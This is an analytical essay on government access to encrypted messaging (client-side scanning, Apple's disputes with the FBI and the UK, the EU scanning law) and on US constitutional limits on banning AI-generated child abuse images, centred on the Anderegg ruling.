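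The third design, client-side scanning, checks messages on the user's own phone before the app encrypts them. The simplest version compares each picture with a list of digital fingerprints, called hashes, of known abuse images. Owners cannot tell from the hashes what their phones are searching for, and a government could add the hash of a political leaflet. *Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021), which shares many authors with *Keys under doormats*, argues that such scanning amounts to bulk interception spread across every device.

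New abuse images are not on any list, so scanning for them requires software that judges what a picture shows. In a hypothetical example, a service carries a billion pictures a day, of which 1,000 show abuse. Software that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest would flag 900 abuse images and about a million innocent ones. People would then have to look through about a million innocent, often private, photographs to find the 900. Any search for something very rare has the same problem. Matching known images makes far fewer mistakes.

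### The Clipper chip and the wiretap law

In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, a device for encrypting phone calls. Each chip had its own key, and two federal agencies would each keep half of a copy. Police with legal authority could obtain both halves. Manufacturers did not have to use the chip.

A year later Matt Blaze, a computer scientist at AT&T and later one of the fifteen experts, found a flaw. Each call carried a block of data from which police could recover its key, but a user could replace this block with a forgery that the receiving chip would accept. The call would stay encrypted, but the agencies' keys would not open it. A competent criminal could therefore have avoided the risk of escrow that honest users still faced. According to Abelson and colleagues, the government abandoned its wider push for key escrow in 2000, under pressure from industry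 and some US allies.

Congress had meanwhile imposed a narrower duty on phone companies. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) of 1994 requires them to build their networks so that they can carry out court-ordered wiretaps. But a phone company does not have to decrypt a customer's communications unless it provided the encryption and has the information needed to decrypt them. The Act also does not forbid anyone to offer encryption that the company cannot undo. Regulators extended the Act to broadband providers in 2005, but it does not cover ordinary messaging apps.

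### Apple and the FBI

In December 2015 a married couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, and died in a shootout with police. The FBI recovered an iPhone that the husband's employer had given him. Investigators could not keep guessing the passcode, because the phone might erase its data after ten wrong attempts.

In February 2016 a magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would disable this feature and let the FBI try passcodes by computer. She relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, a general law that lets courts issue orders to support their other powers. The government said it wanted to open one phone. Apple replied that the software could be adapted for others, and that foreign governments would demand it too. Apple's worry was reasonable, since prosecutors elsewhere in the United States also wanted locked iPhones opened. In a drug case in Brooklyn that month,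 another magistrate judge refused a similar request, holding that the Act did not give him that power.

The day before the California hearing, the Justice Department said that an outside party had offered another way to unlock the phone. A week later the FBI had opened it, and the government dropped the case before any appeals court ruled on the dispute. The department's inspector general found in 2018 that FBI units had not consulted one another properly before the government told the court it needed Apple's help. One unit's contractor had been close to a solution.

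### The British order to Apple

Under section 253 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the British government can issue secret orders that require technology companies to change their services so that investigators can use their powers (Schneier, 2026, *UK Forced to Admit it Served Apple with a Secret Decryption Order*). The government calls these orders technical capability notices.

The notice to Apple concerned Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature for iCloud, Apple's online storage service. By default, Apple holds the encryption keys to a customer's backups and photos. If the customer turns the feature on, only their own devices hold those keys, so Apple cannot read the data even with a warrant. In February 2025, *The Washington Post* reported that Britain had secretly ordered Apple to keep access to such accounts, and Apple withdrew the feature in the UK. anoni.net's *UK secrecy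 over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026) reports that new British users still could not turn it on in late November 2026. Existing users would have to turn it off to keep their iCloud accounts, but Apple had set no deadline.

In October 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Britain had withdrawn the notice and issued another covering only British users. The tribunal then dismissed Apple's challenge because circumstances had changed, according to Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge*. Apple has since brought a second complaint, which the civil liberties group Liberty (2026) made public in August.

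The government consistently refused to confirm that any notice existed. On 19 November 2026 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears national security cases, rejected this secrecy and confirmed that Apple had received one. *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) reports that the judges found adversaries would learn nothing from the confirmation that they could not learn elsewhere. The contents of the notice remain secret. The tribunal has not decided whether the notice is lawful and expects to hear that question in the first half of 2027.

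A government spokesperson told Martin that a judge can authorise a search of a criminal's home, parcel or car, and that "the online world is no different". The comparison leaves out that a warrant lets police break down one suspect's door without forbidding locksmiths to sell stronger locks to everyone else.

The government's stronger argument is that the notice only requires Apple to "maintain" an ability it has used to help police for years. Most customers never turn on the optional feature, so Apple already holds the keys to their data, and the notice adds little to their risk. It harms those who wanted better protection than the default. Some are criminals, but others are journalists or people whose former partners know how to get into their accounts.

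### The EU proposal on scanning

In May 2022 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed a law against child sexual abuse online, which critics named "Chat Control". The draft provided for client-side scanning of end-to-end encrypted messages. According to Rudl (2026), in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*, the European Parliament rejected the scanning provision, and so did the member states after years of argument. Negotiations on a final text began in December 2025.

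A temporary law lets companies voluntarily scan messages for abuse, which EU privacy law would otherwise prohibit. Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo do this. The law lapsed in April 2026 when the EU institutions failed to agree on an extension, and they replaced it in July with one that runs until April 2028. According to the European Parliament's *Temporary derogation from the ePrivacy directive* (2026), the new law excludes any communication to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied". The words "will be" extend the exclusion to client-side scanning, which takes place before encryption.

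The permanent law is still unsettled. anoni.net's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026) reports that by late November 2026 negotiators had provisionally excluded encrypted content, but had not agreed how far voluntary scanning of other messages could go or whether a judge had to approve it. At least nine governments wanted to let companies search for known images, new images and grooming (adults approaching children online for sexual purposes). Parliament wanted to limit searches to known images and specific users, and to require prior approval.

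On 1 December, a French news site published a leaked negotiating document that revived the dispute over encryption. In it, Ireland, which chairs the member states' side of the talks, proposed dropping the express protection for encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. Reuter (2026) reports in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* that the German Bar Association warned this could permit client-side scanning. Scanning would be voluntary for companies but not for their users. Negotiators plan to finish on 8 December, though Reuter considers this far from certain.

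Child protection groups want a quick agreement. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds abuse images and has them taken down, told the Irish government that children's safety was at risk without one (O'Keeffe, 2026, *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law*). Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against the proposal, reports that nearly 600 scientists have signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning (Breyer, 2026, *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*).

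### How often encryption blocks an investigation

The best-known figure on blocked investigations came from the FBI and was too high. FBI director Christopher Wray said repeatedly that in fiscal year 2017 the bureau could not open nearly 7,800 devices that it had legal authority to search. In May 2018 the FBI admitted that it had counted many phones more than once because of errors in combining three databases. *The Washington Post* reported that the true number was probably between 1,000 and 2,000.

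Even an accurate count of locked phones would not show how many cases failed because of them, since police may have had enough evidence without the phone or found the same messages on another phone. The count would also leave out investigations that police never started because they expected to find nothing readable.

Individual cases are more persuasive. In New York, a man was filming on his iPhone when somebody shot him dead. The phone had no passcode, and prosecutors used the video to help convict the killer. If the phone had been locked and investigators had been unable to unlock it, the jury would not have seen the video. In November 2016, the Manhattan district attorney's office had 423 Apple devices that it had lawfully seized in the previous two years and could not open. About a tenth came from murder or attempted murder cases.

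Delay can also do harm. In December 2019 a Saudi air force trainee killed three sailors at a naval base in Pensacola, Florida. The FBI needed more than four months to get into his two iPhones, and then learned that he had been in contact with al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen for years. FBI Director Christopher Wray said the delay had given the gunman's associates time to coordinate their stories and destroy evidence. The FBI got in without Apple's help, so the case supports the claims that encryption slows investigators and that they can sometimes manage without exceptional access.

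The need for access is probably greatest in child abuse cases, because victims are often too young or frightened to report the crime and a company's scan may be the only lead. When the EU's temporary law on scanning was about to lapse, the head of Europol, the EU's police agency, expressed grave concern about the effect on investigations, according to Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations*. She was talking about scanning in general, but companies that adopt end-to-end encryption can no longer scan messages on their own computers, so police lose the same leads.

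The opponents' best historical evidence is a 1992 forecast by an FBI unit, which predicted that within three years encryption and other new technology would leave at most 40% of wiretaps intelligible, and perhaps none. Abelson and colleagues point out that this did not happen, and that by 2015 police had much better surveillance than in the 1990s. People now carry phones that record their movements, and they leave personal data with dozens of companies. The failed forecast is a good reason to distrust official predictions, but few people encrypted anything in 1992, whereas billions now do so by default. Location records also rarely reveal what an abuser wrote to a child.

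### Shared vulnerability and abuse by states

Police and criminals depend on the same phones and software as everyone else, so a weakness in a popular app affects all its users. Abelson and colleagues argue that exceptional access for police would also make systems more complicated. Each new feature can interact with others in unexpected ways, and outside experts would find this one hard to test because police would use it secretly. Hundreds of thousands of developers around the world would have to build it correctly.

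Wiretap functions in phone networks offer a real test of whether access can be limited to the police. In 2004 and 2005, unknown intruders used these functions in Vodafone Greece's equipment to listen to about a hundred phones, including the prime minister's. Chinese agents hacked a Google database of surveillance targets, presumably to learn which of their spies the United States was watching. In 2024, hackers linked to the Chinese government broke into several American phone companies and, according to *The Wall Street Journal*, reached their systems for court-ordered wiretaps. US officials then advised people to use encrypted messaging and calls. These cases do not prove that every access system will fail, but the breached systems were run by large companies with experienced engineers, and most app developers have fewer resources.

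Governments themselves may abuse access. If Britain can require a company to read its users' messages, other countries can demand the same, and a company with customers in many of them may find it hard to refuse. Abelson and colleagues ask whether a British developer whose app has users in China would have to give access to the Chinese police. Requiring a warrant from an independent judge protects people in countries that have independent judges, but elsewhere a dissident's only protection may be that the company is unable to comply.

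Offenders may also switch to other tools. Programmers have published strong encryption software that anyone can install, and no order to Apple or WhatsApp affects it. Organised criminals have paid for special encrypted phones. French and Dutch police broke into one network of these phones, EncroChat, in 2020, and the messages led to more than 6,500 arrests over the next three years. The GCHQ officials argued, however, that criminals would not simply switch services once an access scheme became known. This is plausible for many, because people use the apps their friends use, and even careful criminals make mistakes. Exceptional access would probably help most against careless offenders and least against the terrorists and organised criminals whom governments usually mention first.

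Offenders can evade client-side scanning in a similar way. In September 2025, more than 500 scientists said in an open letter, quoted in Breyer's *'Danger to Democracy'*, that every known method of detecting new abuse images is "fundamentally susceptible to evasion". An offender can alter a picture until the software no longer recognises it, or encrypt it before pasting it into a chat. Signal has said it would leave the EU rather than scan, according to heise online's *400 scientists speak out against chat control*. Its departure would take a secure app away from honest Europeans while offenders looked for unofficial copies.

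### Podchasov v. Russia

The European Court of Human Rights considered a decryption order in *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024). In 2017 Russia's Federal Security Service ordered the messaging company Telegram to provide information to help decrypt the messages of several users suspected of terrorism-related offences. Telegram refused, saying that they had turned on end-to-end encryption and that it could not comply without creating a backdoor that would weaken security for everyone. Russian courts fined the company and ordered internet providers to block the app. Anton Podchasov, a Telegram user, argued that the order violated his right to respect for private life under the European Convention on Human Rights.

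A state may interfere with that right for a legitimate aim, such as preventing crime, if the interference is "necessary in a democratic society", which requires it to be proportionate to the aim. The Court accepted that Russia was pursuing legitimate aims and that criminals use encryption. It unanimously found a violation for three reasons. Russian law required companies to store the contents of everyone's messages, including those of people not suspected of wrongdoing. It gave the security service direct access without adequate safeguards against abuse. And the duty to decrypt end-to-end encrypted messages was disproportionate.

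The Court's reasoning on decryption depends on who would bear the burden. Telegram apparently could not weaken encryption only for the suspects, so an order about a few people would in effect have applied to all its users. A backdoor would make routine surveillance of everyone technically possible, and criminals might exploit it. The Court also noted that experts had identified ways to investigate without weakening encryption for everyone.

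Governments can try to distinguish the case by pointing to their safeguards. Russia's were unusually poor, and Britain requires a senior judge to approve each technical capability notice. But better safeguards answer only the first two objections. A British warrant does not stop a hacker from using the same opening, so Britain would need to show that its demand does not weaken protection for people it does not suspect. Russia left the Convention system in 2022, but Britain remains bound by it, and Apple's challenge concerns whether the notice interferes with Convention rights more than its aim requires. The British government can argue, as Russia could not, that Apple can obey by withdrawing an optional feature instead of breaking it. That may not make the interference smaller, because users lose the protection either way.

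### A penalty for using encryption in a crime

Legislatures could instead punish criminals for using encryption. Since 1999, wilfully using encryption to further a crime has been a separate misdemeanour in Virginia, punishable by up to a year in jail. Bills in Congress in the 1990s would have imposed up to five years for a first offence of using encryption to conceal evidence of a federal felony. Such laws leave everyone's messages secure and affect only people who have committed a crime. They resemble the ban on evidence tampering much more than exceptional access does.

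Making it a separate offence to use encryption in a crime is contested because encryption has become ordinary. In 1999 someone who encrypted an email had probably gone to some trouble. Today a thief who arranges to sell a stolen bicycle on WhatsApp or a fraudster who opens a banking website uses encryption without thinking about it. If the law covers them, it adds a second punishment to almost any crime that involves a phone, and prosecutors can use the extra charge to press defendants into pleading guilty. Civil liberties groups also object that such laws treat a normal security measure as suspicious. Legislators could limit the offence to people who chose encryption in order to hide the crime, but prosecutors would then struggle to prove that a defendant used a common app for that reason.

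The penalty also does little to preserve evidence. Prosecutors must first prove the underlying crime, which they cannot do if encryption has hidden it. The extra punishment therefore falls on people whose encryption failed or who were convicted on other evidence. It might deter some offenders from using encryption, but those who expect encryption to prevent a conviction have little reason to fear a penalty that applies only after conviction.

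### The cost to people who obstruct nothing

The ban on tampering with evidence is easy to accept because people can avoid its burden by not tampering, and prosecutors must prove that the person who shredded a file meant to obstruct an investigation. Even a bank customer who splits legally obtained cash into smaller deposits has chosen to evade a report. Exceptional access to encrypted data reduces users' security without requiring proof that they meant to obstruct anything, and they cannot avoid the loss by behaving well.

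Defenders of government access can reply that other duties also fall on innocent people. Anyone who deposits $19,000 in cash is recorded in a government database, and gun owners must accept serial numbers on their guns. The principle of fair play supports such duties. But the bank's report takes only a few minutes of an honest customer's time and some of their privacy, and a serial number doesn't make a gun work less well. Weakening encryption reduces the protection people use it for. The harm is also uneven, since most users would never notice it, while a few could lose their savings or reveal a source to a violent government.

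Strong encryption also harms people who obstruct nothing, including children whose abusers police would otherwise have found. A government that rejects exceptional access accepts some of that harm. Encryption also protects some victims, for example by letting abused children communicate securely with adults they trust, a use mentioned in the EU's temporary law. Both policies harm innocent people, so the argument has to depend on how much harm each one does and whether police can get the evidence in another way.

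### Six questions about exceptional access

The primary wrongs include murder, terrorism and child abuse, which are as grave as any that an obstruction-based rule addresses. But an access system built for those crimes could also be used for lesser ones unless the law restricted it, and police would have an obvious reason to ask for broader access.

The intent requirement is missing because the duty falls on companies, whether or not any user has a guilty purpose. A warrant partly makes up for this by requiring police to give a judge some reason for suspicion before they read anyone's messages. It controls who may lawfully read the messages, but the company weakens security when it builds the system, before any judge has seen an application. Indiscriminate scanning lacks even the warrant's protection, since the software examines everyone's pictures to identify suspects.

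Nearly everyone the duty affects is innocent. In the economic model of proxy crimes, each person's loss might be tiny in an ordinary year, but it includes a small chance of disaster. If an access system for 100 million people had a 1% yearly chance of a breach that cost each of them $200, the expected loss would be $200 million a year. Nobody knows the real chance, and a dollar figure would leave out harms such as the death of an informant exposed by a breach.

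Exceptional access would preserve some evidence, mostly against offenders who stay with popular apps, but the FBI's mistaken count makes it hard to say how much. A government that wants to require it should first publish how many serious investigations failed because of encryption after police had tried other methods. Large companies could afford the engineering, but small developers and volunteers who maintain free software might have to give up. Users with the most dangerous enemies would suffer the most harm.

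One of several narrower rules allows police to hack a particular suspect's phone with a warrant, as the FBI did in San Bernardino. This can put other people at risk, because police who rely on a flaw have a reason not to tell the manufacturer about it. The 2017 WannaCry attack, which disrupted hospitals across England, used a hacking tool leaked from the US National Security Agency. But hacking each phone takes effort, which discourages police from doing it to everyone, and the law can require them to report flaws after a limited time.

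Britain can also order a suspect to unlock a device, and those who refuse face up to two years in prison, or five in cases of national security or child indecency. This puts the burden on the person under investigation, although it can punish someone who has forgotten a password. In the United States, such an order may conflict with the right against self-incrimination, and state supreme courts have disagreed on the question. For abuse images, the European Parliament's plan for judges to approve searches of specific users would spare most people from being searched, but it would find fewer offenders who are not already suspects. These methods would miss some evidence that exceptional access could reach, and governments have not shown that the difference is large enough to justify weakening everyone's security.

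## AI-generated child abuse images and the US Constitution

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) means images or video of the sexual abuse of children. Virtual CSAM depicts no real child, but AI image generators can now make it look like a photograph. Banning it keeps people who own real abuse photographs from escaping conviction by claiming that a computer made them, but it also punishes people who have only virtual images.

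Congress has passed such bans twice, in 1996 and 2003, and courts have cut back both. In August 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit applied the older precedents to AI images in *United States v. Anderegg*, in an opinion by Judge John Lee. The judges had doubts about the result but thought the Supreme Court had left them no choice.

### Obscene films at home and photographs of real children

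The First Amendment protects freedom of speech, but not obscenity. Under a 1973 test, a work is obscene if it meets three conditions: the average person, applying community standards, would find that it appeals to a prurient interest in sex; it shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way; and, taken as a whole, it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

A state can punish people for selling obscene films but not for keeping them at home. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court threw out the conviction of a man who had three reels of obscene film in his house. Georgia argued that it was protecting his mind from the effects of obscenity. Justice Thurgood Marshall replied that the government had "no business" telling people what they may read or watch alone at home. In a footnote, the Court left open whether compelling reasons might justify a ban on possessing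 other kinds of material.

The Court treated pictures of real children differently. In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), it allowed states to ban the sale of CSAM even if it is not obscene, because producers abuse children to make it, each copy is a lasting record that harms the child again as it circulates, and sales give producers a reason to make more. *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) extended this to private possession, in the case of a man who had four photographs at home. The Court said Ohio was trying to destroy a market that exploits children, not to control his thoughts. It added that abusers use such pictures to persuade other children to take part in sexual activity.

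Only that last reason could apply to a picture that shows no real child.

### The 1996 ban and the government's four arguments

The Child Pornography Prevention Act of 1996 extended the federal ban to any image that "is, or appears to be, of a minor" engaging in sexually explicit conduct. The wording covered images made entirely by computer and films in which adult actors play teenagers. A first offence of possession carried up to five years in prison, and distribution up to fifteen. A trade association for the adult entertainment industry, the publisher of a book on nudism, a painter of nudes and a photographer challenged the Act.

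In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), six of the nine Supreme Court justices voted to strike down the ban on virtual images. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for five of them, observed that the Act did not require prosecutors to show that a work was obscene, so it could apply to films with serious value, such as *Traffic* and *American Beauty*. The government could not rely on *Ferber*, because that case concerned how producers made the images, not what the images communicated. The *Ferber* opinion had also mentioned simulation as a lawful alternative for artists who needed such a scene.

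The government offered four reasons for banning virtual images anyway, and Kennedy rejected each of them.

One of the government's reasons for the ban was that abusers might show the images to children to seduce them. Kennedy answered that the government cannot ban speech fit for adults because it might reach children, but can punish adults who misuse it. Another reason was that the images whet paedophiles' appetites and encourage them to commit abuse. Kennedy replied that a tendency to encourage crime is not enough reason to ban speech, and that the government had shown only a remote connection between the images and actual abuse.

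The government also argued that the market for real CSAM would survive unless Congress banned the substitutes. Kennedy found this implausible. He reasoned that if buyers could not tell the two apart, few producers would risk prison for abusing a child when they could use a computer instead. His answer works for producers who want money, but not for someone who abuses a child and films it because he wants to, or for buyers who would pay extra for proof that the child is real.

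The last reason was the difficulty of proof. As computer images improved, even experts might be unable to tell whether a picture showed a real child, and guilty people would go free. Kennedy answered, "The Government may not suppress lawful speech as the means to suppress unlawful speech." He wrote that the argument turned the First Amendment upside down. Under the Constitution, it is better to let some unprotected speech go unpunished than to risk silencing protected speech. His answer did not depend on how many prosecutions had failed.

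### The incomplete defence in the 1996 Act

As a fallback, the government asked the Court to read the Act as a law that shifted the burden of proof to the accused, because it included an affirmative defence. A person accused of distributing an image could avoid conviction by proving that its makers had used only adults and that nobody had marketed it as showing children.

Kennedy saw serious constitutional difficulties in making people prove their speech was lawful to avoid a felony conviction. Someone who did not make a film may have no way to identify the actors, or even prove that they exist. If the government, with its laboratories and investigators, found it hard to tell real images from virtual ones, an innocent owner would find it at least as hard.

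He did not decide whether a defence could ever save such a law, because this one was too incomplete to do so. It did not apply to possession, so a film distributor could prove that every actor was an adult, escape conviction for distributing the film, and still go to prison for owning copies of it. The separate defence for possession was much narrower and covered only people who had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police. The defence for distributors also did not protect people who made images entirely by computer, although they could show most clearly that no child had taken part.

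### What Thomas and O'Connor thought might change

Justice Clarence Thomas voted to strike down the Act but would not adopt Kennedy's principle. He thought the government's best argument was that defendants could escape conviction by claiming their images were computer-generated. In 2002 the facts did not support it, because the government could not name one defendant acquitted on that basis. Thomas wrote that technology might eventually stop prosecutors from proving that any image showed a real child. The government might then have a compelling interest in restricting a narrow category of lawful speech, perhaps through a ban with a proper affirmative defence.

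Justice Sandra Day O'Connor (2002), dissenting in part, agreed that Congress could not ban films in which adults play teenagers, but she would have upheld the ban on virtual images. She declined to place those images wholly outside the First Amendment. She conceded that perhaps no defendant had yet succeeded by claiming that real images were computer-generated, but she thought it reasonable to worry that one would, because computer graphics were improving so fast. She cited the animated film *Final Fantasy* as a sign of what was coming. In her view, Congress does not have to wait for a harm before legislating against it. Chief Justice William Rehnquist and Justice Antonin Scalia joined this part of her opinion.

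O'Connor also proposed reading "appears to be" in the Act more narrowly, as "virtually indistinguishable from". The challengers had said that "appears to be" could cover suggestive cartoons and statues. Her reading fits the argument from proof much better than the Act's own words do, because no juror would mistake a cartoon for a photograph. She also pointed out that the challengers had given no example of a wholly computer-generated work with serious value that the ban would reach.

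Her last point is hard to rebut on the facts of 2002, but it does not address Kennedy's objection to punishing people for lawful speech in order to convict other people. That objection applies to any lawful picture, whether or not it has value.

### The PROTECT Act and obscenity

Congress tried again within a year with the PROTECT Act of April 2003, which created section 1466A of Title 18. The section forbids producing, distributing, receiving or possessing an obscene picture of a minor engaging in sexually explicit conduct. It covers depictions "of any kind", including drawings and computer-generated images, and prosecutors do not have to prove that the minor exists.

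Congress avoided the problem that defeated the 1996 Act by requiring obscenity, which the First Amendment does not protect. But obscenity depends on how offensive a picture is and whether it has value, not on how closely it resembles a photograph. Section 1466A therefore covers an obscene cartoon that could never help a guilty person escape conviction, and it omits a perfectly realistic image if a jury does not find it obscene. This makes the law poorly suited to protecting prosecutors' ability to prove guilt, though that may not matter to legislators who mainly want to condemn the material.

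In practice, federal authorities now use the obscenity statutes mainly to supplement child pornography charges. *The Myth Revisited* (Kinsley, 2026), which reviews prosecutions from 2015 to 2025, finds that federal cases against producers of adult pornography have all but disappeared.

Another part of the 2003 Act forbids offering or seeking material in a way that presents it as real CSAM. The Supreme Court upheld it in *United States v. Williams* (2008), because the First Amendment does not protect offers to engage in illegal transactions. Someone who advertises synthetic pictures as photographs of real abuse can be guilty under this provision even though the pictures show no real child.

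### The case against Steven Anderegg

In October 2023, Meta reported that an Instagram user had sent what looked like AI-generated abuse images to a minor's account. The sender wrote that he had made them by typing descriptions into Stable Diffusion, an image generator that people can run on their own computers. Police traced the account to Steven Anderegg, a software engineer in Wisconsin, and searched his home. They allege that he had installed Stable Diffusion on his laptop with add-ons that let it produce sexual images. The Independent reports that his devices held more than 13,000 AI-generated images.

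When the Justice Department announced the charges in 2024, Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco said that "CSAM generated by AI is still CSAM". Prosecutors nevertheless brought all four charges under obscenity statutes. They accused Anderegg of producing, distributing and possessing obscene images of minors, and of transferring them to a child under sixteen. The government later conceded that the images do not show any actual child and that nobody can link them to one.

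In 2025 the trial judge, James Peterson, dismissed the possession charge under *Stanley* but kept the charges of production, distribution and transfer to a minor. The government appealed the dismissal, so possession at home was the only charge before the Seventh Circuit.

The government first argued that *Stanley* did not apply. It said Anderegg had used interstate commerce, since his laptop had crossed state lines and he had downloaded Stable Diffusion from the internet. Judge Lee answered that Stanley's films had almost certainly crossed state lines too, and that the government had admitted it would rely only on possession at home. The government also said that *Stanley* protected only obscene material about adults. But the 1969 decision had depended on the man keeping the films at home, not on their content.

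### Proof, and children who do not exist

The government then argued that protecting real children was a compelling reason to override *Stanley*. It said that offenders could use the images to groom children, that the images might make abuse seem normal, and that a ban would shrink the market for real CSAM. The Supreme Court had rejected all three arguments in 2002. Kennedy had left room for evidence of a "significantly stronger, more direct connection" between virtual images and abuse, but the Seventh Circuit found that the government had only repeated its old arguments.

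The judges looked at some research themselves and found it inconclusive. The US Sentencing Commission reported in 2021 that 43.9% of offenders sentenced for possessing child pornography had engaged in aggravating conduct before or during the offence. In 2012 it had reported that most research did not find that viewing such material, in the absence of other risk factors, causes people to commit sex offences. Neither finding isolates the effect of images that show no real child.

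The government had more evidence for its argument about proof than it had in 2002. It said AI images were becoming indistinguishable from photographs, so allowing people to keep them at home would make prosecutions over real CSAM extremely complicated and might protect the guilty. It also said police would spend limited time searching for children who do not exist instead of real ones. Judge Lee acknowledged "some misgivings" but held that the argument about proof was the same one Kennedy had rejected. Only the Supreme Court can overrule its own decisions, so the panel unanimously affirmed the dismissal.

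One part of this reasoning is questionable. Kennedy rejected the government's arguments in a case about a law that threatened respected films, while Anderegg's charge covered only obscene images, which by definition have no serious value. A reason too weak to justify banning *American Beauty* might be strong enough to justify banning worthless pictures. But *Stanley* already protected worthless films. To overcome *Stanley*, the government needed a type of reason the Supreme Court had accepted, and the only one available was the harm to real victims in *Osborne*. The lower court's decision was probably correct under existing precedent, though the Supreme Court could reasonably draw the line elsewhere.

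The worry that investigators will search for children who don't exist is also a weak reason to punish possession at home. Investigators usually spend time on a synthetic image after someone sends or posts it and a platform reports it, and the law already punishes distribution. An image that never leaves its maker's laptop can mislead police only if they seize the laptop for some other reason.

### A request for guidance

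Judge Lee also wrote a concurrence, which Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026) reproduces with the main opinion. Judge Joshua Kolar joined it, so two of the panel's three judges asked the Supreme Court for guidance if a suitable case arises. The concurrence quotes Thomas's prediction that technology might defeat prosecutions and adds that, according to some experts, "that day may have arrived". It also cites warnings from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearing house for reports of such images, that AI images strain investigators and make real victims harder to identify.

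Judge Lee raised another issue that the government had not. Researchers have found hundreds of real abuse images in a major dataset used to train image generators. Demand for synthetic images could increase demand for real ones if developers or users want real CSAM to train models on, which would bring the case closer to *Osborne*. This is a better argument than the one Kennedy dismissed, because it gives synthetic images a connection to real victims that did not exist in 2002. It would need evidence that someone seeks out real images for training, since a dataset can also contain them by accident. Judge Lee said the record was insufficient to evaluate these questions.

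Clay Calvert and Daniel Lyons, legal scholars at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, want the precedents revisited. Lyons (2026), in *Court Decision Shines Light on AI-Generated Child Pornography*, argues that the justices in 2002 could not have imagined AI-generated CSAM at scale, and that this at least warrants reconsidering the reasons for their decision. Calvert (2026), in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, thinks *Anderegg* shows that the Supreme Court needs to clarify the law.

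If the Court narrowed *Stanley*, people would lose only the right to keep obscene images of this kind at home. If it overruled *Free Speech Coalition*, Congress could again ban realistic images that are not obscene, perhaps including scenes in serious films. Lyons is right that scale is new, but scale affects some of Kennedy's answers more than others. It bears on how many prosecutions might fail, but hardly on whether the state may punish one person's lawful speech to make another person easier to convict.

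Civil liberties groups oppose even the narrower change. The Center for Online Safety and Liberty's *COSL files an anti-thoughtcrime amicus brief* (2025) objects to making it a crime to have "obscene" fictional content at home. By contrast, *Virtual Harm, Real Consequences* argues that legislatures can already ban AI-generated child abuse images under existing exceptions to the First Amendment.

Not all other courts have agreed with the Seventh Circuit. A federal court refused to dismiss charges against Cody Prater, an Ohio man, for receiving and possessing obscene AI images, and a jury convicted him, according to the Justice Department's *Repeat Sex Offender Convicted of Child Exploitation Offenses*. Prater also had real CSAM.

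By August 2026, 46 states had also criminalised AI-generated CSAM, according to KQ2, a Missouri television station. Jessica Seitz, who runs the Missouri Network Against Child Abuse, told the station that a Supreme Court ruling could remove those protections. The government's ordinary deadline for asking the Court to hear *Anderegg* was 23 November, though a justice can extend it by up to 60 days.

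### Altered pictures of real children

None of these rulings protects people who make sexual images of an identifiable child. The 1996 Act separately banned morphed images, in which someone alters an innocent picture of a real child to make it sexual. Nobody challenged that provision in 2002, but Kennedy noted that such images affect the interests of real children and are in that sense closer to *Ferber*.

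AI has made this category larger. Pfefferkorn's *Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery* describes how people use small add-on files, trained on pictures, to make an image generator produce new images of existing abuse victims. The images themselves harm those victims, so a ban on such images needs no argument about detection and is not an obstruction-based rule.

### Does the objection depend on how many prosecutions fail?

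Kennedy's answer to the government's argument about proof sounds absolute, which would mean that no number of acquittals could justify the ban. Thomas's answer depends on whether problems of proof actually lead to acquittals. On Thomas's view, the government lost in 2002 because it lacked evidence that they do, and it could win with better evidence.

An example with invented numbers shows what a court could learn from a count of failures. Suppose police catch 1,000 people with realistic images, 900 of them with photographs of real children and 100 with only synthetic pictures. If prosecutors can prove that the child is real in 95% of the 900 cases, 45 guilty people escape. A ban on both kinds of image would let prosecutors convict those 45, along with the 100 whose pictures show no real child. If prosecutors can prove it in only 40% of the 900 cases, the ban would let them convict 540 more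 guilty people and the same 100 others. The trade-off is much better in this second case, which is the situation Thomas had in mind.

But better image generators may also change how many people have real photographs and how many have synthetic pictures. Suppose the mix becomes 100 people with real photographs and 900 with synthetic pictures. If proof still succeeds in 40% of cases, the ban now convicts 60 more people who have real photographs, along with the 900 who have synthetic pictures. The technology that makes proof harder may therefore also make the ban more over-inclusive, so even someone who accepts Thomas's approach needs to consider more than the number of failed prosecutions.

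The case for Kennedy's principle is strongest when nobody doubts that an image is synthetic. The government conceded that Anderegg's pictures were synthetic, so convicting him of possession would not have solved any problem of proof in his case. His pictures also don't hide anyone else's crime. The owner of a real photograph can claim that it is synthetic whether or not Anderegg keeps his pictures, because the technology and a law that treats real and synthetic images differently make that excuse possible. Keeping a synthetic picture at home removes no evidence, unlike grinding the serial number off a gun, which makes that gun harder to trace.

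Defenders of a ban can reply, as the government did about bank reports, that a rule works only if nobody may opt out. If Anderegg may keep synthetic images, they can argue, everyone with real ones will say that theirs are synthetic too. They can add that he gives up nothing of value by obeying. This reply has some force, and it is why a total refusal to consider enforcement goes too far. If prosecutors could hardly ever prove that a child was real, the ban on possessing real CSAM would do little to protect the children in the photographs.

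Still, this excuse has limited use. A person accused of distributing real CSAM who proves that it was synthetic may still be guilty of a felony, because section 1466A punishes distributing obscene synthetic images with the same range of sentences. The courts have also held that *Stanley* gives nobody a right to receive obscene material, so downloading it remains a crime. Claiming that an image is synthetic is a complete defense mainly for someone accused only of possession, when prosecutors cannot show how he got it. Even then, if he has many images, prosecutors need to prove only that one of them shows a real child.

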